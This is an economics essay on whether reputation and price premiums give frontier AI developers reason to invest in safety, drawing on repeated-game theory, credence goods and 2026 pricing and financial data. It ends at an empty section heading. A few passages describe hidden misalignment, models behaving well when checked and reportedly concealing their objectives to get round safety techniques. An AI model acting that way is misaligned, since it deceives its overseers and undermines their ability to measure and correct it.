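# Reputation as a Safety Incentive for Frontier AI Developers, and Where Repeated-Game Theory Says It Fails

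## Why would a good name make an AI developer careful?

In economics, a firm's reputation is how outsiders expect it to behave, based on its past conduct. A good reputation is worth money because people buy more from a seller they trust and pay higher prices. A seller that expects to trade again therefore has a reason not to cheat, since it may lose in future sales what it gains by cheating today. Economists use this idea to explain how trade survives in markets where buyers cannot check quality in advance and no contract could describe it fully.

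The same reasoning applies to frontier AI developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Careful work takes money and time. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) list costs including extra testing, research into social effects, profitable products left unbuilt and the possible loss of a lead over rivals. They add that care should still be in a company's own interest if it looks far enough ahead and deals repeatedly with customers, regulators and others who want safety.

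### What the buyer can see

A business that pays for access to an AI model cannot watch the developer train it, test it or guard it against theft. Askell and colleagues compare the problem to judging the safety of aviation software, which no ordinary customer can do. Buyers who cannot tell a safe model from a risky one will not pay more for the safe one. The damage this does depends on what buyers find out later.

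Economists sort goods by when buyers learn their quality. In *The Economics of Credence Goods*, Dulleck and Kerschbamer give the examples of petrol, whose quality everyone knows; clothes, which a shopper can inspect before paying; and wine, which is an experience good because buyers can judge it only by drinking it. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added the credence good, whose quality the buyer may not learn even after using it. The usual example is car repair, because a driver whose car runs again cannot tell whether it needed the new part, or even whether the mechanic fitted one. Patients face the same difficulty. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss study of seven major operations, which found that the average person was a third more likely to have one than a physician or a member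 of a physician's family.

An AI model is partly one kind of good and partly the other. Customers notice wrong answers, slow responses and outages in use, often within days, and seem to act on them. Anthropic's revenue grew 45% in the third quarter of 2026, to $16.8 billion, which was slow by the company's standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the slowdown to a period of weaker practical quality in the company's models relative to rivals'. Mowshowitz also mentions a data-retention problem and a possible seasonal dip, so the quarter is only weak evidence of how buyers respond.

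Freedom from hidden misalignment is much closer to a credence quality. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer did not intend, and the misalignment is hidden if the model behaves well whenever someone checks. Until something goes wrong, its users get the same good answers as users of an aligned model. Unlike a mechanic, who knows which parts went into the car, the developer may not know either. In October 2026 Anthropic published its prospectus, the document a company files before first selling shares to the public. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports the company's warning that its models have become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result".

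Rare catastrophes are hard to judge for the simpler reason that even a careless developer can go years without one. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful developer's model causes a disaster once in 500 years on average and a careless developer's model once in 50. Over three years, the careless firm has a 94% chance of a clean record, against 99% for the careful one, so a clean record over that period gives a customer almost no evidence about which firm it is dealing with.

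Theory gives less reason for hope about credence goods than about wine. Chiu and Karni (2020), in *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, model customers who cannot assess the service they need before or after buying it, and find no equilibrium without fraud. Dulleck and Kerschbamer show that a market can keep experts honest if, among other conditions, customers can either verify what the expert did or hold the expert liable for an inadequate result. An AI developer's customers can verify little about how it trained a model, so its reputation for safety must draw on evidence beyond their own experience, such as outside tests, accidents elsewhere and reports from former employees.

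### A game of trust

A small game from *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) shows why the future matters. Its payoffs are simple enough to work through by hand, and it translates easily to AI. The developer does either careful or careless work. The buyer, who cannot observe which before deciding, either trusts the developer and builds the developer's model deep into the business, or holds back and uses the model only for minor tasks. In each cell, the developer's payoff comes first and the buyer's second.

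| | Buyer trusts | Buyer holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer is careful** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Developer is careless** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the buyer does, the developer earns one more by being careless, getting 3 instead of 2 if the buyer trusts it and 1 instead of 0 if not. The buyer does better by trusting only if the chance of careful work is above one half. A buyer who understands the developer's incentives puts that chance at zero and does not trust the developer. Each then gets 1, although careful work and trust would have given the developer 2 and the buyer 3. A promise of care does not help, since a developer that meant to be careless would make the same promise.

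Now suppose the two sides play this game every year, and buyers can see what happened in earlier years. The developer values later payoffs less. If its annual discount rate is r, a payoff one year away is worth δ = 1/(1 + r) times the same payoff today, where δ is the discount factor. At a discount rate of 25%, δ is 0.8.

Suppose that buyers trust the developer until they discover careless work, and hold back for ever afterwards. A developer that is always careful earns 2 every year, which is worth 2/(1 − δ) in total. A developer that turns careless earns 3 this year and 1 in every later year, or 3 + δ/(1 − δ). Care pays at least as well when

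2/(1 − δ) ≥ 3 + δ/(1 − δ), that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

With a discount factor δ of 0.8, care is worth 10 to the developer and carelessness 7. With δ at 0.4, care is worth about 3.3 and carelessness about 3.7, so buyers stop trusting the developer. Their threat to withhold trust is believable because once they expect careless work, they lose by trusting, and once they withhold trust, the developer has no reason to take care.

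The threshold is only one half, which allows a discount rate of up to 100% a year, because the temptation to be careless is modest in this example. If careless work on a trusted model paid 10 instead of 3, the developer would need a δ of at least 8/9, which means a discount rate of 12.5% or less. The threshold also depends on the profit from future sales, and so on the price margin that a trusted firm can charge.

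Products, including AI models, sometimes fail even when their developers have been careful. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, adds such failures to a similar game, in which a working product is worth 1 to the buyer and costs the seller e to make properly. If carefully made products never fail, trust requires δ > e. If they fail with probability α, it requires δ > e/(1 − α). When e is 0.6 and one carefully made product in ten fails, the threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.67. If buyers left for ever after one failure, no seller would survive, so instead they stay away for a while, or some leave and others stay. Honest sellers are sometimes punished for failures that weren't their fault, because the threat of punishment is needed to keep sellers honest.

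Cabral also points out that a seller has little to fear from ruining its name if it can start again under a new one. This matters less at the frontier of AI, where a new name is very expensive to establish. Anthropic, for example, has raised $141 billion, by Mowshowitz's account. A firm's reputation can also outlast its managers. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, separated the reputation from the individuals who hold it at any one time.

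### Good and bad equilibria

The folk theorem is the general result behind these examples. If the players are patient enough, a repeated game has an equilibrium for any feasible set of payoffs that gives each player at least what that player could secure alone. Lasting trust is one of many such outcomes. In Mailath and Samuelson's game, a patient developer's average payoff can be anything from 1 to 2. It gets 2 if it is always careful and always trusted, and 1 if it is always careless and never trusted, which is also what happens when the two sides meet only once.

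MacLeod's *Reputations, Relationships and the Enforcement of Incomplete Contracts* (2006) describes how poor quality sustains itself. Buyers expect poor quality at any price. The seller expects them not to come back, whatever it delivers, so it delivers poor quality, which confirms both expectations. Repeated dealings therefore make care possible but don't guarantee it, and the theory is equally consistent with an AI market in which everybody punishes safety lapses and one in which nobody does.

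The prospect of forgiveness also gives a developer less to fear from being careless. After a lapse, both sides would gain by going back to trust, since payoffs of 2 and 3 are better than 1 and 1, and the developer can foresee this. MacLeod's remedy is to arrange the deal so that whoever has to punish loses nothing by doing it, for example with a warranty that leaves the buyer indifferent between staying and leaving. But a customer that has rebuilt its business around one model would strongly prefer to stay.

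### Two meanings of reputation

So far we have assumed that everyone knows the developer wants profit, and its reputation has meant the future profit it would lose by cheating. Many economists instead use "reputation" to mean people's beliefs about what kind of firm they are dealing with. Cabral calls the first "trust", meaning that people expect a firm to behave a certain way, and keeps "reputation" for the second. *Seller Reputation* (Bar-Isaac and Tadelis, 2008) distinguishes hidden actions from hidden information. For example, a client may worry that a consultant will be lazy (a hidden action) or lacks ability (hidden information).

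The two meanings lead to different predictions about a long safe record. In the repeated game with known motives, as Mailath and Samuelson stress, ten careful years give buyers no more reason to expect an eleventh than they had at the start. Buyers are protected because care is still profitable, and if the payoffs change, the record gives them no assurance. If buyers are unsure what kind of firm they face, each careful year is evidence about its motives, and a firm interested only in profit may gain by imitating one that would be careful at any cost.

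MacLeod further divides the belief into a reputation for ability and a reputation for integrity. The distinction matters for AI because a developer could be sincere in its safety promises and still not know how to keep them.

### Who can punish

A developer's reputation matters most obviously to its customers, many of which are companies that build its model into their own products. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models a single developer that sells to several such companies. When the model misbehaves, say by giving a travel agency's customers bad legal advice, the agency bears the cost. The developer still has some reason to invest in safety, because its customers will pay higher fees for a safer model. But the fees do not return the full value of the investment, so the developer may invest too little. Tsoy limits the analysis to everyday errors like this one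 and excludes catastrophic risks.

Employees see more than customers do, and they can leave before anything has gone wrong. Jacob Coxon joined Anthropic in 2026 for its safety reputation, according to the website The State of AI, and resigned the same year. Frontier developers compete hard for researchers, and a firm that attracts people with its principles can lose those people if it seems to drop them.

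Investors can sell their shares or refuse to invest more. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus runs to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's, according to Mills (2026), *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. The analyst Rolfes, in Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, expects a serious model failure to hurt shareholders through lawsuits, tighter regulation, higher security costs, slower deployment and lost trust among business customers, all of which are losses to the company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the document has little about the risks to everyone else.

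Governments can punish developers most severely, because they are large customers and also make the laws, but they may punish a developer for keeping a restriction rather than for being careless. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the government use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War then designated the company a national security risk. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and that customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

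A developer's mistakes can harm people who buy nothing from it, just as faulty brakes endanger pedestrians as well as drivers (an example from Askell and colleagues). These people have no purchases to withhold, so they depend on one of the other audiences to act for them.

### What the argument needs

Any of these audiences can keep a developer careful only if being trusted will earn it more in the future than being distrusted. Otherwise it has nothing to lose. Outsiders must also be able to detect careless work, or the developer in the game could collect 3 every year. They must then respond to what they detect, and a customer with no good alternative may not.

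Reputation keeps a developer careful only if there is no known last round. In a final year the developer has no future sales to protect and will be careless. Buyers foresee this and hold back, which removes the reward for care in the year before. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier year, back to the first. However, MacLeod reports that people in experiments usually cooperate early in a repeated game and begin to cheat as the end approaches. Even so, reputation would offer little protection if the last rounds are the most dangerous.

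Finally, a developer must stand to lose about as much as it could gain by cutting corners. The prospect of losing its future profits and its investors' money may be enough to deter it from shipping an unreliable product. That prospect is a much weaker deterrent if cutting corners might win an entire market, or if the harm could exceed everything the company is worth.

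## How large must the price premium be to keep a seller honest?

Adam Smith remarked in 1776 that goldsmiths and jewellers earned more than other workers of equal or greater skill, because customers had to trust them with precious metals. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, cite the remark as an early form of their own idea that a high price keeps a seller honest by giving it something to lose, and they work out how high the price has to be.

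To isolate this effect, Klein and Leffler leave out everything else that might keep a seller honest. In their model, no court enforces promises about quality, and managers care only about profit. The product is an experience good, and buyers freely tell one another about its quality, so a seller that cheats one buyer loses them all for good. Even this threat is too weak in a perfectly competitive market, because competition pushes the price down to the cost of careful production. An honest seller then makes no profit on later sales and loses nothing when they stop. Buyers who understand this pay only for quality they can check before buying, so nobody supplies anything better.

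### The basic condition

Take a seller that sells one unit a year. A careful unit costs c_H to make, a careless one costs c_L, and buyers pay p for a unit they expect to be careful. The price premium, m, is the honest seller's profit on each unit, p − c_H. At a discount rate of r, the same profit in every year from next year on is worth (p − c_H)/r today. Honesty is therefore worth

(p − c_H) + (p − c_H)/r.

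A seller that cheats earns p − c_L this year and nothing afterwards. Honesty pays if

(p − c_H) + (p − c_H)/r ≥ p − c_L.

Subtracting p − c_H from both sides leaves (p − c_H)/r ≥ c_H − c_L. The left side is the future profit that a cheat gives up, and the right side is what it saves by being careless once. Multiplying by r gives

p − c_H ≥ r(c_H − c_L).

Suppose a unit costs $100 to make carefully and $80 to make carelessly, and the discount rate is 10%. The premium must be at least 10% of the $20 difference, which is $2, so the price must be at least $102. At that price, a seller who cheats saves $20 now but gives up $2 a year forever, which is also worth $20 today.

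The premium has to be spread over many sales. Rao and Monroe (1996) point out in *Causes and Consequences of Price Premiums* that if the buyer paid it all in the first transaction, the seller would have no premium left to lose.

A seller that has lost its reputation may still earn something, as the distrusted developer did in the trust game above. *Discretionary Latitude and the Nature of Relational Contracting* (Wu and Roe, 2007) allows for this. If the seller could earn u a year without its reputation, the premium must be at least u + r(c_H − c_L). If u is $3, the minimum premium in the example rises from $2 to $5.

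A cheating seller may also sell more than usual before its reputation suffers. If it can double its output for the year at the same unit cost, the premium has to be $4.44, and if it can sell five times as much, the premium has to be $16.67. At eleven times the usual output, no premium is large enough, because each dollar added to the price earns the cheat as much in one year as it earns the honest seller over its whole future. In Klein and Leffler's more general version, a sufficient premium exists as long as the extra output is less than 1/r times normal output, or 20 times at an interest rate of 5%. Few manufacturers could expand that fast. Klein and Leffler give money as an example of a product whose output could exceed this limit, since it costs almost nothing to print, and governments usually supply it. Software is also nearly free to copy, but an AI developer needs computing power for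 every query it answers, which slows any sudden expansion.

### Slow and uncertain discovery

Buyers often take longer than a year to notice careless work, or never notice it. Let q be the chance in each year that they discover it. A year of carelessness still saves c_H − c_L, but it now costs the seller its future premium only with probability q. Honesty pays if q(p − c_H)/r ≥ c_H − c_L, or

p − c_H ≥ (r/q)(c_H − c_L).

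The same condition also rules out cheating several years in a row, because a seller who cheats without being caught faces the same choice a year later. If q is one in five, the premium in the example has to be $10.

Now suppose instead that buyers always find out, but only after T years. The cheat saves c_H − c_L in each of those years and then loses everything. In terms of the discount factor δ, its savings are worth (c_H − c_L)(1 − δ^T)/(1 − δ) today, and the premiums it loses are worth (p − c_H)δ^T/(1 − δ). Honesty pays if the loss is at least as large as the savings. Cancelling 1 − δ and dividing by δ^T gives

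p − c_H ≥ ((1 + r)^T − 1)(c_H − c_L).

With a lag of five years, the premium has to be $12.21. When T is 1, the formula reduces to the basic condition.

| How buyers find out | Premium at r = 10% | Premium at r = 25% |
|---|---|---|
| For certain, after one year | $2.00 | $5.00 |
| With a chance of one in five each year | $10.00 | $25.00 |
| For certain, after five years | $12.21 | $41.04 |

A one-in-five chance of detection each year also means an average wait of five years, but it deters cheating more than a fixed five-year lag does. Buyers may catch the cheat early, and an early loss is larger in today's money. The difference grows quickly as the wait gets longer. With an average wait of 50 years, the premium has to be $100, compared with more than $2,300 for a fixed lag of 50 years.

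Carl Shapiro's working paper *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation* (1980) derives equivalent formulas. In his model, buyers who only partly lower their opinion of a firm after one bad product have the same effect as a low chance of discovery. Infrequent purchases also raise the premium, because r is the discount rate between one sale and the next. If customers buy every month and notice poor quality within the month, the relevant rate is about 0.8% and the premium in the example is 16 cents. If they buy once in ten years, the premium is almost $32. Klein and Leffler suggest that restaurant chains have an advantage here, since travellers who rarely visit the same branch twice can still judge the chain by its other branches.

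These differences matter for AI safety. Recall the careful developer that causes a disaster once in 500 years on average and the careless one that causes one every 50. If buyers learn only from disasters and abandon any developer that has one, the yearly chance of punishment is q = 0.02 for the careless firm and α = 0.002 for the careful one. Allowing for the innocent firm's risk, the condition becomes

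p − c_H ≥ (c_H − c_L)(r + α)/(q − α).

The required premium is now $113 on a unit that costs $100 to make. If outside tests caught careless work half the time and never flagged a careful firm, $4 would be enough. Rao and Monroe conclude that no premium can keep the seller of a true credence good honest.

Safety work is mostly a cost per model, not per sale, so yearly totals may be easier to use. Suppose a developer could save $1 billion a year by cutting safety work. At a discount rate of 10% and a one-in-five chance of discovery, at least $500 million of its yearly profit must depend on its reputation to deter it from doing so. If only disasters reveal carelessness, that figure rises to about $5.7 billion.

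### Where the extra profit goes

If honest sellers earn $2 more than their costs on every unit, other firms will want to enter the market, which would normally push the price down. Klein and Leffler argue that the price cannot fall here, because buyers know that a seller charging $101 would gain by cheating, so they do not buy from it.

Firms compete for the extra profit in other ways, by spending money on things that are worth nothing without the brand, such as a logo, an expensive sign or a carpet cut to fit one particular shop. They keep spending until the total equals the value of the future premiums. In the example, a premium of $2 a year is worth $20, so a firm that sells a million units a year sinks $20 million into its name, which is exactly what it could save by cheating for a year. The investment works like a bond that the firm forfeits if it cheats, and the premium is only a normal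 10% return on the bond. If cheating has a one in five chance of being discovered each year, the bond has to be $100 million.

A firm is deterred from cheating by the future income it would lose, not by the money it has already spent, which it cannot get back either way. For this reason, Klein and Leffler state their condition in terms of price above *salvageable* cost, meaning the costs a firm could avoid or recover if its customers left. A factory with no resale value can therefore deter cheating in the same way as spending on a brand. Suppose that $5 of the $100 unit cost is the normal yearly return on such a factory. A firm that charges $100 makes no economic profit, but it would still lose $5 a year if its customers left, which is more than the $2 loss needed to keep it honest. Buyers can trust this firm without paying a premium over full cost.

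Franchise companies use the same principle when they own the land under a branch and lease it to the operator. The operator pays for fixtures it cannot remove and loses them if the company ends the lease. Even assets that others would buy give some security, because selling them takes time and the firm earns no interest on the money until they sell. For an AI developer, chips and data centres that other companies would rent give less security than their cost suggests. Money spent on training a model gives more security, to the extent that nobody else would pay for the model.

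Selling several products under one name can also reduce the premium needed on each. If customers disappointed with one product abandon the whole range, the firm risks its profits on every product when it lowers the quality of one.

### Building a name at a loss

*Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983) derives the same premium by considering a firm that has no reputation yet. Buyers judge a firm by the quality of its last product. A newcomer has no previous product to judge, so buyers pay it only what the lowest quality costs to make. If they paid more, firms would enter with the worst goods the law allows, sell them once at a profit and leave.

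An honest entrant in the example therefore makes a careful unit for $100 and sells it for $80. It loses $20 in its first year and earns the premium every year after that. With a premium of $2, the entrant gets a 10% return on its $20 loss and just breaks even. A larger premium would attract more entrants, and a smaller one would tempt established firms to cheat. Shapiro's premium is therefore exactly r(c_H − c_L), while Klein and Leffler's condition alone sets only a minimum.

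An established firm in this model looks very profitable, but only because accountants do not count its early losses as an investment. Shapiro warns against treating such profits as evidence of market power, since the firm faces competitors with equally good reputations and newcomers can join them by taking the same early losses. Newcomers may still struggle to find investors who will wait for a return, a problem the model leaves out.

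In *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* (1982), Shapiro studied firms that choose their quality once and for all. They choose lower quality than they would if buyers could observe it immediately, because they benefit from a good reputation only after a delay.

The premium also depends on the lowest quality a firm can get away with. Suppose a law bans the $80 version, and the cheapest legal one costs $90 to make. A cheat can now save only $10, so the premium falls from $2 to $1 and an honest entrant loses $10 in its first year instead of $20. Buyers of careful products gain, while people who wanted the cheap version lose. Shapiro finds that the best standard is strict enough to ban some products that people would like to buy. In this model, regulation lowers the premium needed to keep sellers honest but does not replace reputation. But the law has to be enforceable,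 and Klein and Leffler note that regulators also struggle to define every important aspect of quality in advance.

Faster learning by buyers also lowers the premium. In a version of the model where firms choose how much to sell as well as how good to make it, the premium depends on the discount rate divided by the speed at which buyers learn, so doubling that speed helps as much as halving the discount rate. Slow learning raises the premium, which acts like a tax on quality. Some people buy a worse product to avoid it, and others buy nothing. The premium also leads each firm to produce more than is efficient, so the market has too few firms.

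Better information and stricter standards would both reduce the value of the reputations that firms have already built. A firm with a good reputation may therefore resist measures that would make reputation work better.

### Evidence from markets

The theory is hard to test with market data because the premium is price minus cost, and researchers seldom know a seller's true costs or a product's true quality. In 1996, fifteen years after Klein and Leffler's article, Rao and Monroe found no systematic study of whether such premiums existed. They offered eleven predictions for others to test, one of which is that premiums are larger when buyers take longer to discover quality.

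As limited evidence, Klein and Leffler noted that in 1978 unbranded products had 7% of the market for ordinary aspirin but only 1% for children's aspirin. Parents seem to pay more for assurance when a bad product would do more harm. The difference in market share fits the theory, but it could also reflect a simple preference for familiar names, and it doesn't measure how careful the manufacturers were.

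Rao and Monroe describe a survey in which Rao and Bergen asked senior purchasing executives about their most recent purchase. For products whose quality buyers can judge only through use, the executives who cared most about quality were more likely to report paying extra. For products that buyers can inspect beforehand, those executives were less likely to report paying extra, presumably because careful buyers shop around. Both results agree with the theory, but the survey measured what executives believed about prices, not sellers' actual margins.

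Montgomery and Wernerfelt's study of prices unexpectedly found that products that shared a brand name with other products were consistently cheaper than those that did not. Rao and Monroe explain that a firm with a valuable name already has a lot to lose, so it needs a smaller premium on each product. This agrees with Klein and Leffler's point about firms that sell a whole range. But this explanation also makes the theory hard to refute, because a high price for a branded product can count as the premium and a low price as a sign that the brand has made the premium unnecessary.

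### Evidence from laboratories

In a laboratory, researchers set the costs and can see who cheats. Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, created markets in which no outside party enforced quality. Buyers mostly made private offers to particular sellers rather than to the whole market. They stopped dealing with sellers who delivered poor quality, and in lasting relationships sellers delivered high quality and received a generous share of the gains.

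Wu and Roe repeated the experiment in the United States with small changes. In each session, five buyers and seven sellers, all students, traded for fifteen rounds for real money. Buyers offered a price for a promised quality between 1 and 10. The seller then chose the actual quality, which cost the seller between 0 and 18 points and was worth 10 points per level to the buyer. The buyer had to pay the agreed price whatever the seller delivered, and could respond only by trading with someone else in the next round. This design is close to Klein and Leffler's model, except that buyers did not learn which sellers had cheated other buyers.

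In four sessions with these rules, the students made 290 trades. Sellers promised an average quality of 8.06 but delivered 5.82, falling short in 61% of trades. When the experimenters enforced the promises in other sessions, average quality was 8.95. Purely selfish players who knew the number of rounds would have delivered a quality of 1 throughout. The threat of losing customers therefore kept quality far above the selfish level, but well below the enforced level. Quality also dropped as the last round approached. Buyers who could reduce the payment after seeing the quality received an average of 7.12.

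In *Discretionary Latitude and Relational Contracting*, a later version of the same paper, Wu and Roe (2007) also mention several studies of real markets. Sellers seem to behave better when buyers can see past quality, but it is hard to tell whether the premium is the reason. Wu and Roe think Klein and Leffler's mechanism best describes cases where poor quality has severe consequences, such as unsafe products or negligent medical care.

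The laboratory markets tested reputation under easy conditions because buyers learned the exact quality immediately after every trade. In the formulas, q and T were both 1.

### Would buyers really leave together?

Klein and Leffler's punishment requires every customer to leave a firm that cheats, including the many it did not harm. As in the trust game, a firm that expects to lose its other customers will cheat whoever remains, so even a customer who is satisfied or likes the price has a selfish reason to leave. But if everyone expects everyone else to stay, staying can be just as sensible.

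Some customers may also never hear that a firm has cheated. Rao and Monroe object that most firms can find new customers who don't know about their past, and Klein and Leffler accept that ignorant or forgetful buyers increase the premium. If half the customers in the example leave after a year and the other half never find out, the firm can keep cheating the second half forever, and the premium needed to keep it honest rises from $2 to $24.

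*Competition and Relational Contracts* (2004), a follow-up experiment by Brown, Falk and Fehr, shows that sellers may behave well without any boycott. Ten buyers had only seven sellers to choose from, so every seller could be sure of finding another buyer, and only the cheated buyer knew when a seller had cheated. The experiment, including comparison markets with different rules, had 255 participants in 15 sessions. Sellers performed as well as in the earlier experiment, where they had competed for buyers. Brown and colleagues reason that a seller will stay honest if its present buyer pays more than strangers would. The prospect of losing that relationship can keep the seller honest even if other buyers never learn why it ended.

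Rao and Monroe note that buyers, too, can break promises. A seller that accepts a small premium on each sale relies on customers to return, but they may not if they have many suppliers to choose from. If the seller instead asks for the whole premium in advance, it no longer has a reason to be honest. Klein and Leffler's model largely avoids this problem because customers choose at random among all the honest sellers. Any one customer may go elsewhere, but others arrive, and the seller needs only steady total sales. A developer that depends on a few very large customers has less of this protection.

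### Why should a high price reassure anyone?

Buyers seldom know what a product costs to make. A price of $110 might include a premium of $10, or the firm might be inefficient and have no premium to lose. The economist Tibor Scitovsky worried in 1945 that if people judge quality by price, sellers can use high prices to manipulate them. Klein and Leffler answer that a price also affects the seller's incentives, so buyers are right to trust a price that includes a large enough margin. They claim only that people learn from experience which kinds of seller tend to cheat them, not that shoppers know the theory.

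Visible spending can help buyers estimate the margin. A firm that pays a celebrity a huge fee for an advertisement must expect enough profit on later sales to recover the money. On this view, the celebrity does not need to use the product, and the firm has good reason to publicise the fee. Klein and Leffler admit that firms can cheat here too, for instance by buying a local slot on a national television programme and then boasting about appearing on it.

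Phillip Nelson had argued that good products advertise more because satisfied customers come back. Richard Schmalensee showed that if buyers take advertising as a sign of quality, the worst producers may advertise most. Klein and Leffler argue that any firm with enough future profit at stake has a reason to be careful, and that advertising matters because it shows the firm has that profit at stake. Their argument does not assume that some firms are naturally better than others.

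A high price can also reassure buyers when quality is fixed and only the seller knows it. In Bagwell and Riordan's *High and Declining Prices Signal Product Quality* (1991), a high price reduces sales, and a low-quality firm loses more profit on each lost sale because its costs are lower. A high price can therefore signal high quality. As more buyers learn the quality for themselves, the high-quality firm no longer needs the signal and lowers its price, so a falling price is a sign that buyers are better informed.

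In Klein and Leffler's model, a seller has less reason to stay honest when it expects its price to fall, because today's margin deters cheating only if the seller expects to earn a similar margin later. A seller that charges $110 now but expects rivals to force the price down to its cost of $100 next year has no future premium to lose by cheating.

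## Do falling AI prices leave a premium worth protecting?

In October 2026 American businesses paid about half as much per unit of AI use as they had in February. Developers have less reason to be careful if the price drop has reduced the margins they expect to earn, but their costs may have fallen as well.

### The price of a fixed level of ability

The research group Epoch AI used five benchmark tests, covering mathematics, science and games such as chess, to track the lowest cost of reaching a given score with AI at different dates (Roodman and Bye, 2026, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). In January 2025, an OpenAI model could score 75% on a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level science for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer OpenAI model did equally well for $0.0004 a question.

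Across the benchmarks, the cost of achieving a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell by 66% a quarter at first and about half as fast two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first companies to reach a new level can briefly charge a premium before competition and better technology bring the price down. They also warn that benchmark costs are only a rough guide to what customers pay.

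A developer that trained one model and then sold it for years would soon have almost no margin left to protect. But frontier developers release new models every few months, so most of the profit they could lose is from models they have not built yet.

### What businesses pay

Developers charge most business customers by the token, a piece of text slightly shorter than a word. Ramp, which helps businesses manage their spending, calculates what its customers actually pay per million tokens. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that this effective price fell 41% between March and September 2026, from $1.15 to 68 cents. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that by late October the price was 48% below its February peak. A separate index from the firm Silicon Data had fallen 54% since May.

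These indexes can fall even when no developer cuts a price, because customers move to cheaper models. Frontier models' share of use among Ramp's customers dropped from 53% in early August to 45% by September. Customers also use AI for longer tasks, in which the model rereads a lot of stored text, and developers charge much less for stored text than for new text.

Developers also cut their list prices. The changes below are from *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026). Prices are in dollars per million tokens, first for text the model reads and then for text it writes.

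| Date in 2026 | Change | Old price | New price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 July | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Luna, its small model | 1 / 6 | 0.20 / 1.20 |
| 21 August | OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | 5 / 30 | 4 / 20 |
| 1 September | Anthropic replaces Fable 5 with Fable 5.1 | 10 / 50 | 10 / 50 |
| 22 September | OpenAI replaces GPT-5.6 Sol with GPT-6 Sol | 4 / 20 | 2 / 10 |
| 22 September | Anthropic replaces Opus 5 with Opus 5.5 | 5 / 25 | 4 / 20 |

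The price of the most capable models hardly moved. Fable 5.1 cost the same as Fable 5, and in September OpenAI charged the same $10 and $50 for its top model, GPT-6 Astra. A customer who always bought the best model therefore saw no cut in the main list price, although the cost of any fixed level of ability was falling sharply. That customer's bill may still have fallen, because Anthropic cut its charge for rereading stored text by 75% with Fable 5.1. Woolf estimates that this reduced the cost of using the model for programming by 70% to 75%.

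### From prices to margins

The chips that run AI models became more expensive to rent in 2026, while tokens became cheaper. In *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, Phillips (2026) concludes that the industry is unlikely to make lasting profits soon. But the cost of a token also depends on how much chip time it takes to produce. If rents rise by 50% and a new model needs half the chip time, the cost per token falls by a quarter. Anthropic attributed the lower price of Opus 5.5 to its lower computing needs.

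Prices can also fall because investors are covering a developer's losses, as Nils Lehr objected in a comment on Roodman and Bye's article. A developer's accounts are a better guide to its margin than its prices are.

Anthropic's prospectus contains the most detailed figures. In the first half of 2026, the company had revenue of $16.28 billion and spent $2.4 billion running its models for customers (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). That left about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue to pay for research, staff and everything else. Kahn puts its spending on computing for research at $9.7 billion.

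The $9.7 billion research figure is hard to reconcile with others from Anthropic's filings. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) puts the company's total computing costs in the second quarter at $5.6 billion. If Kahn's two figures are separate costs, that leaves $6.5 billion of computing costs for the first quarter. But the company's total operating expenses in that quarter were only about $6.4 billion, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). The $9.7 billion may include the cost of serving customers, or research costs other than computing. On any of these readings, research took more than half of what remained after Anthropic served its customers.

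Third-quarter results show how much the finances of the two largest independent developers differ. The operating results below exclude some costs, including share-based pay.

| | Revenue | Adjusted operating result | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, second quarter | $11.6 billion | $2.2 billion profit | 19% |
| Anthropic, third quarter | $17.0 billion | $2.5 billion profit | 15% |
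| OpenAI, second quarter | $6.7 billion | $10.1 billion loss | −150% |
| OpenAI, third quarter | $10.0 billion | $10.9 billion loss | −109% |

Anthropic's profit rose in dollars but fell as a share of revenue. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price cuts on new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million compared with the previous quarter. That excludes any revenue lost when customers switched to cheaper models. Over the same period, Anthropic's computing bill rose by more than $4 billion, to about $9.9 billion, a figure from the Chinese business site 财经网's *Anthropic第三季度营收170亿美元* (2026). Nolan attributes most of the fall in the percentage margin to expensive computing bought at short notice, not to price cuts. Including the cost of shares and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' charitable donations,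 Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million.

The two companies' revenues are not fully comparable because Anthropic counts everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, as 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026) explains. OpenAI's reported loss combines the cost of serving customers with the cost of research, so OpenAI may be earning a healthy margin on each token or selling tokens below cost.

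### Adapting the premium condition

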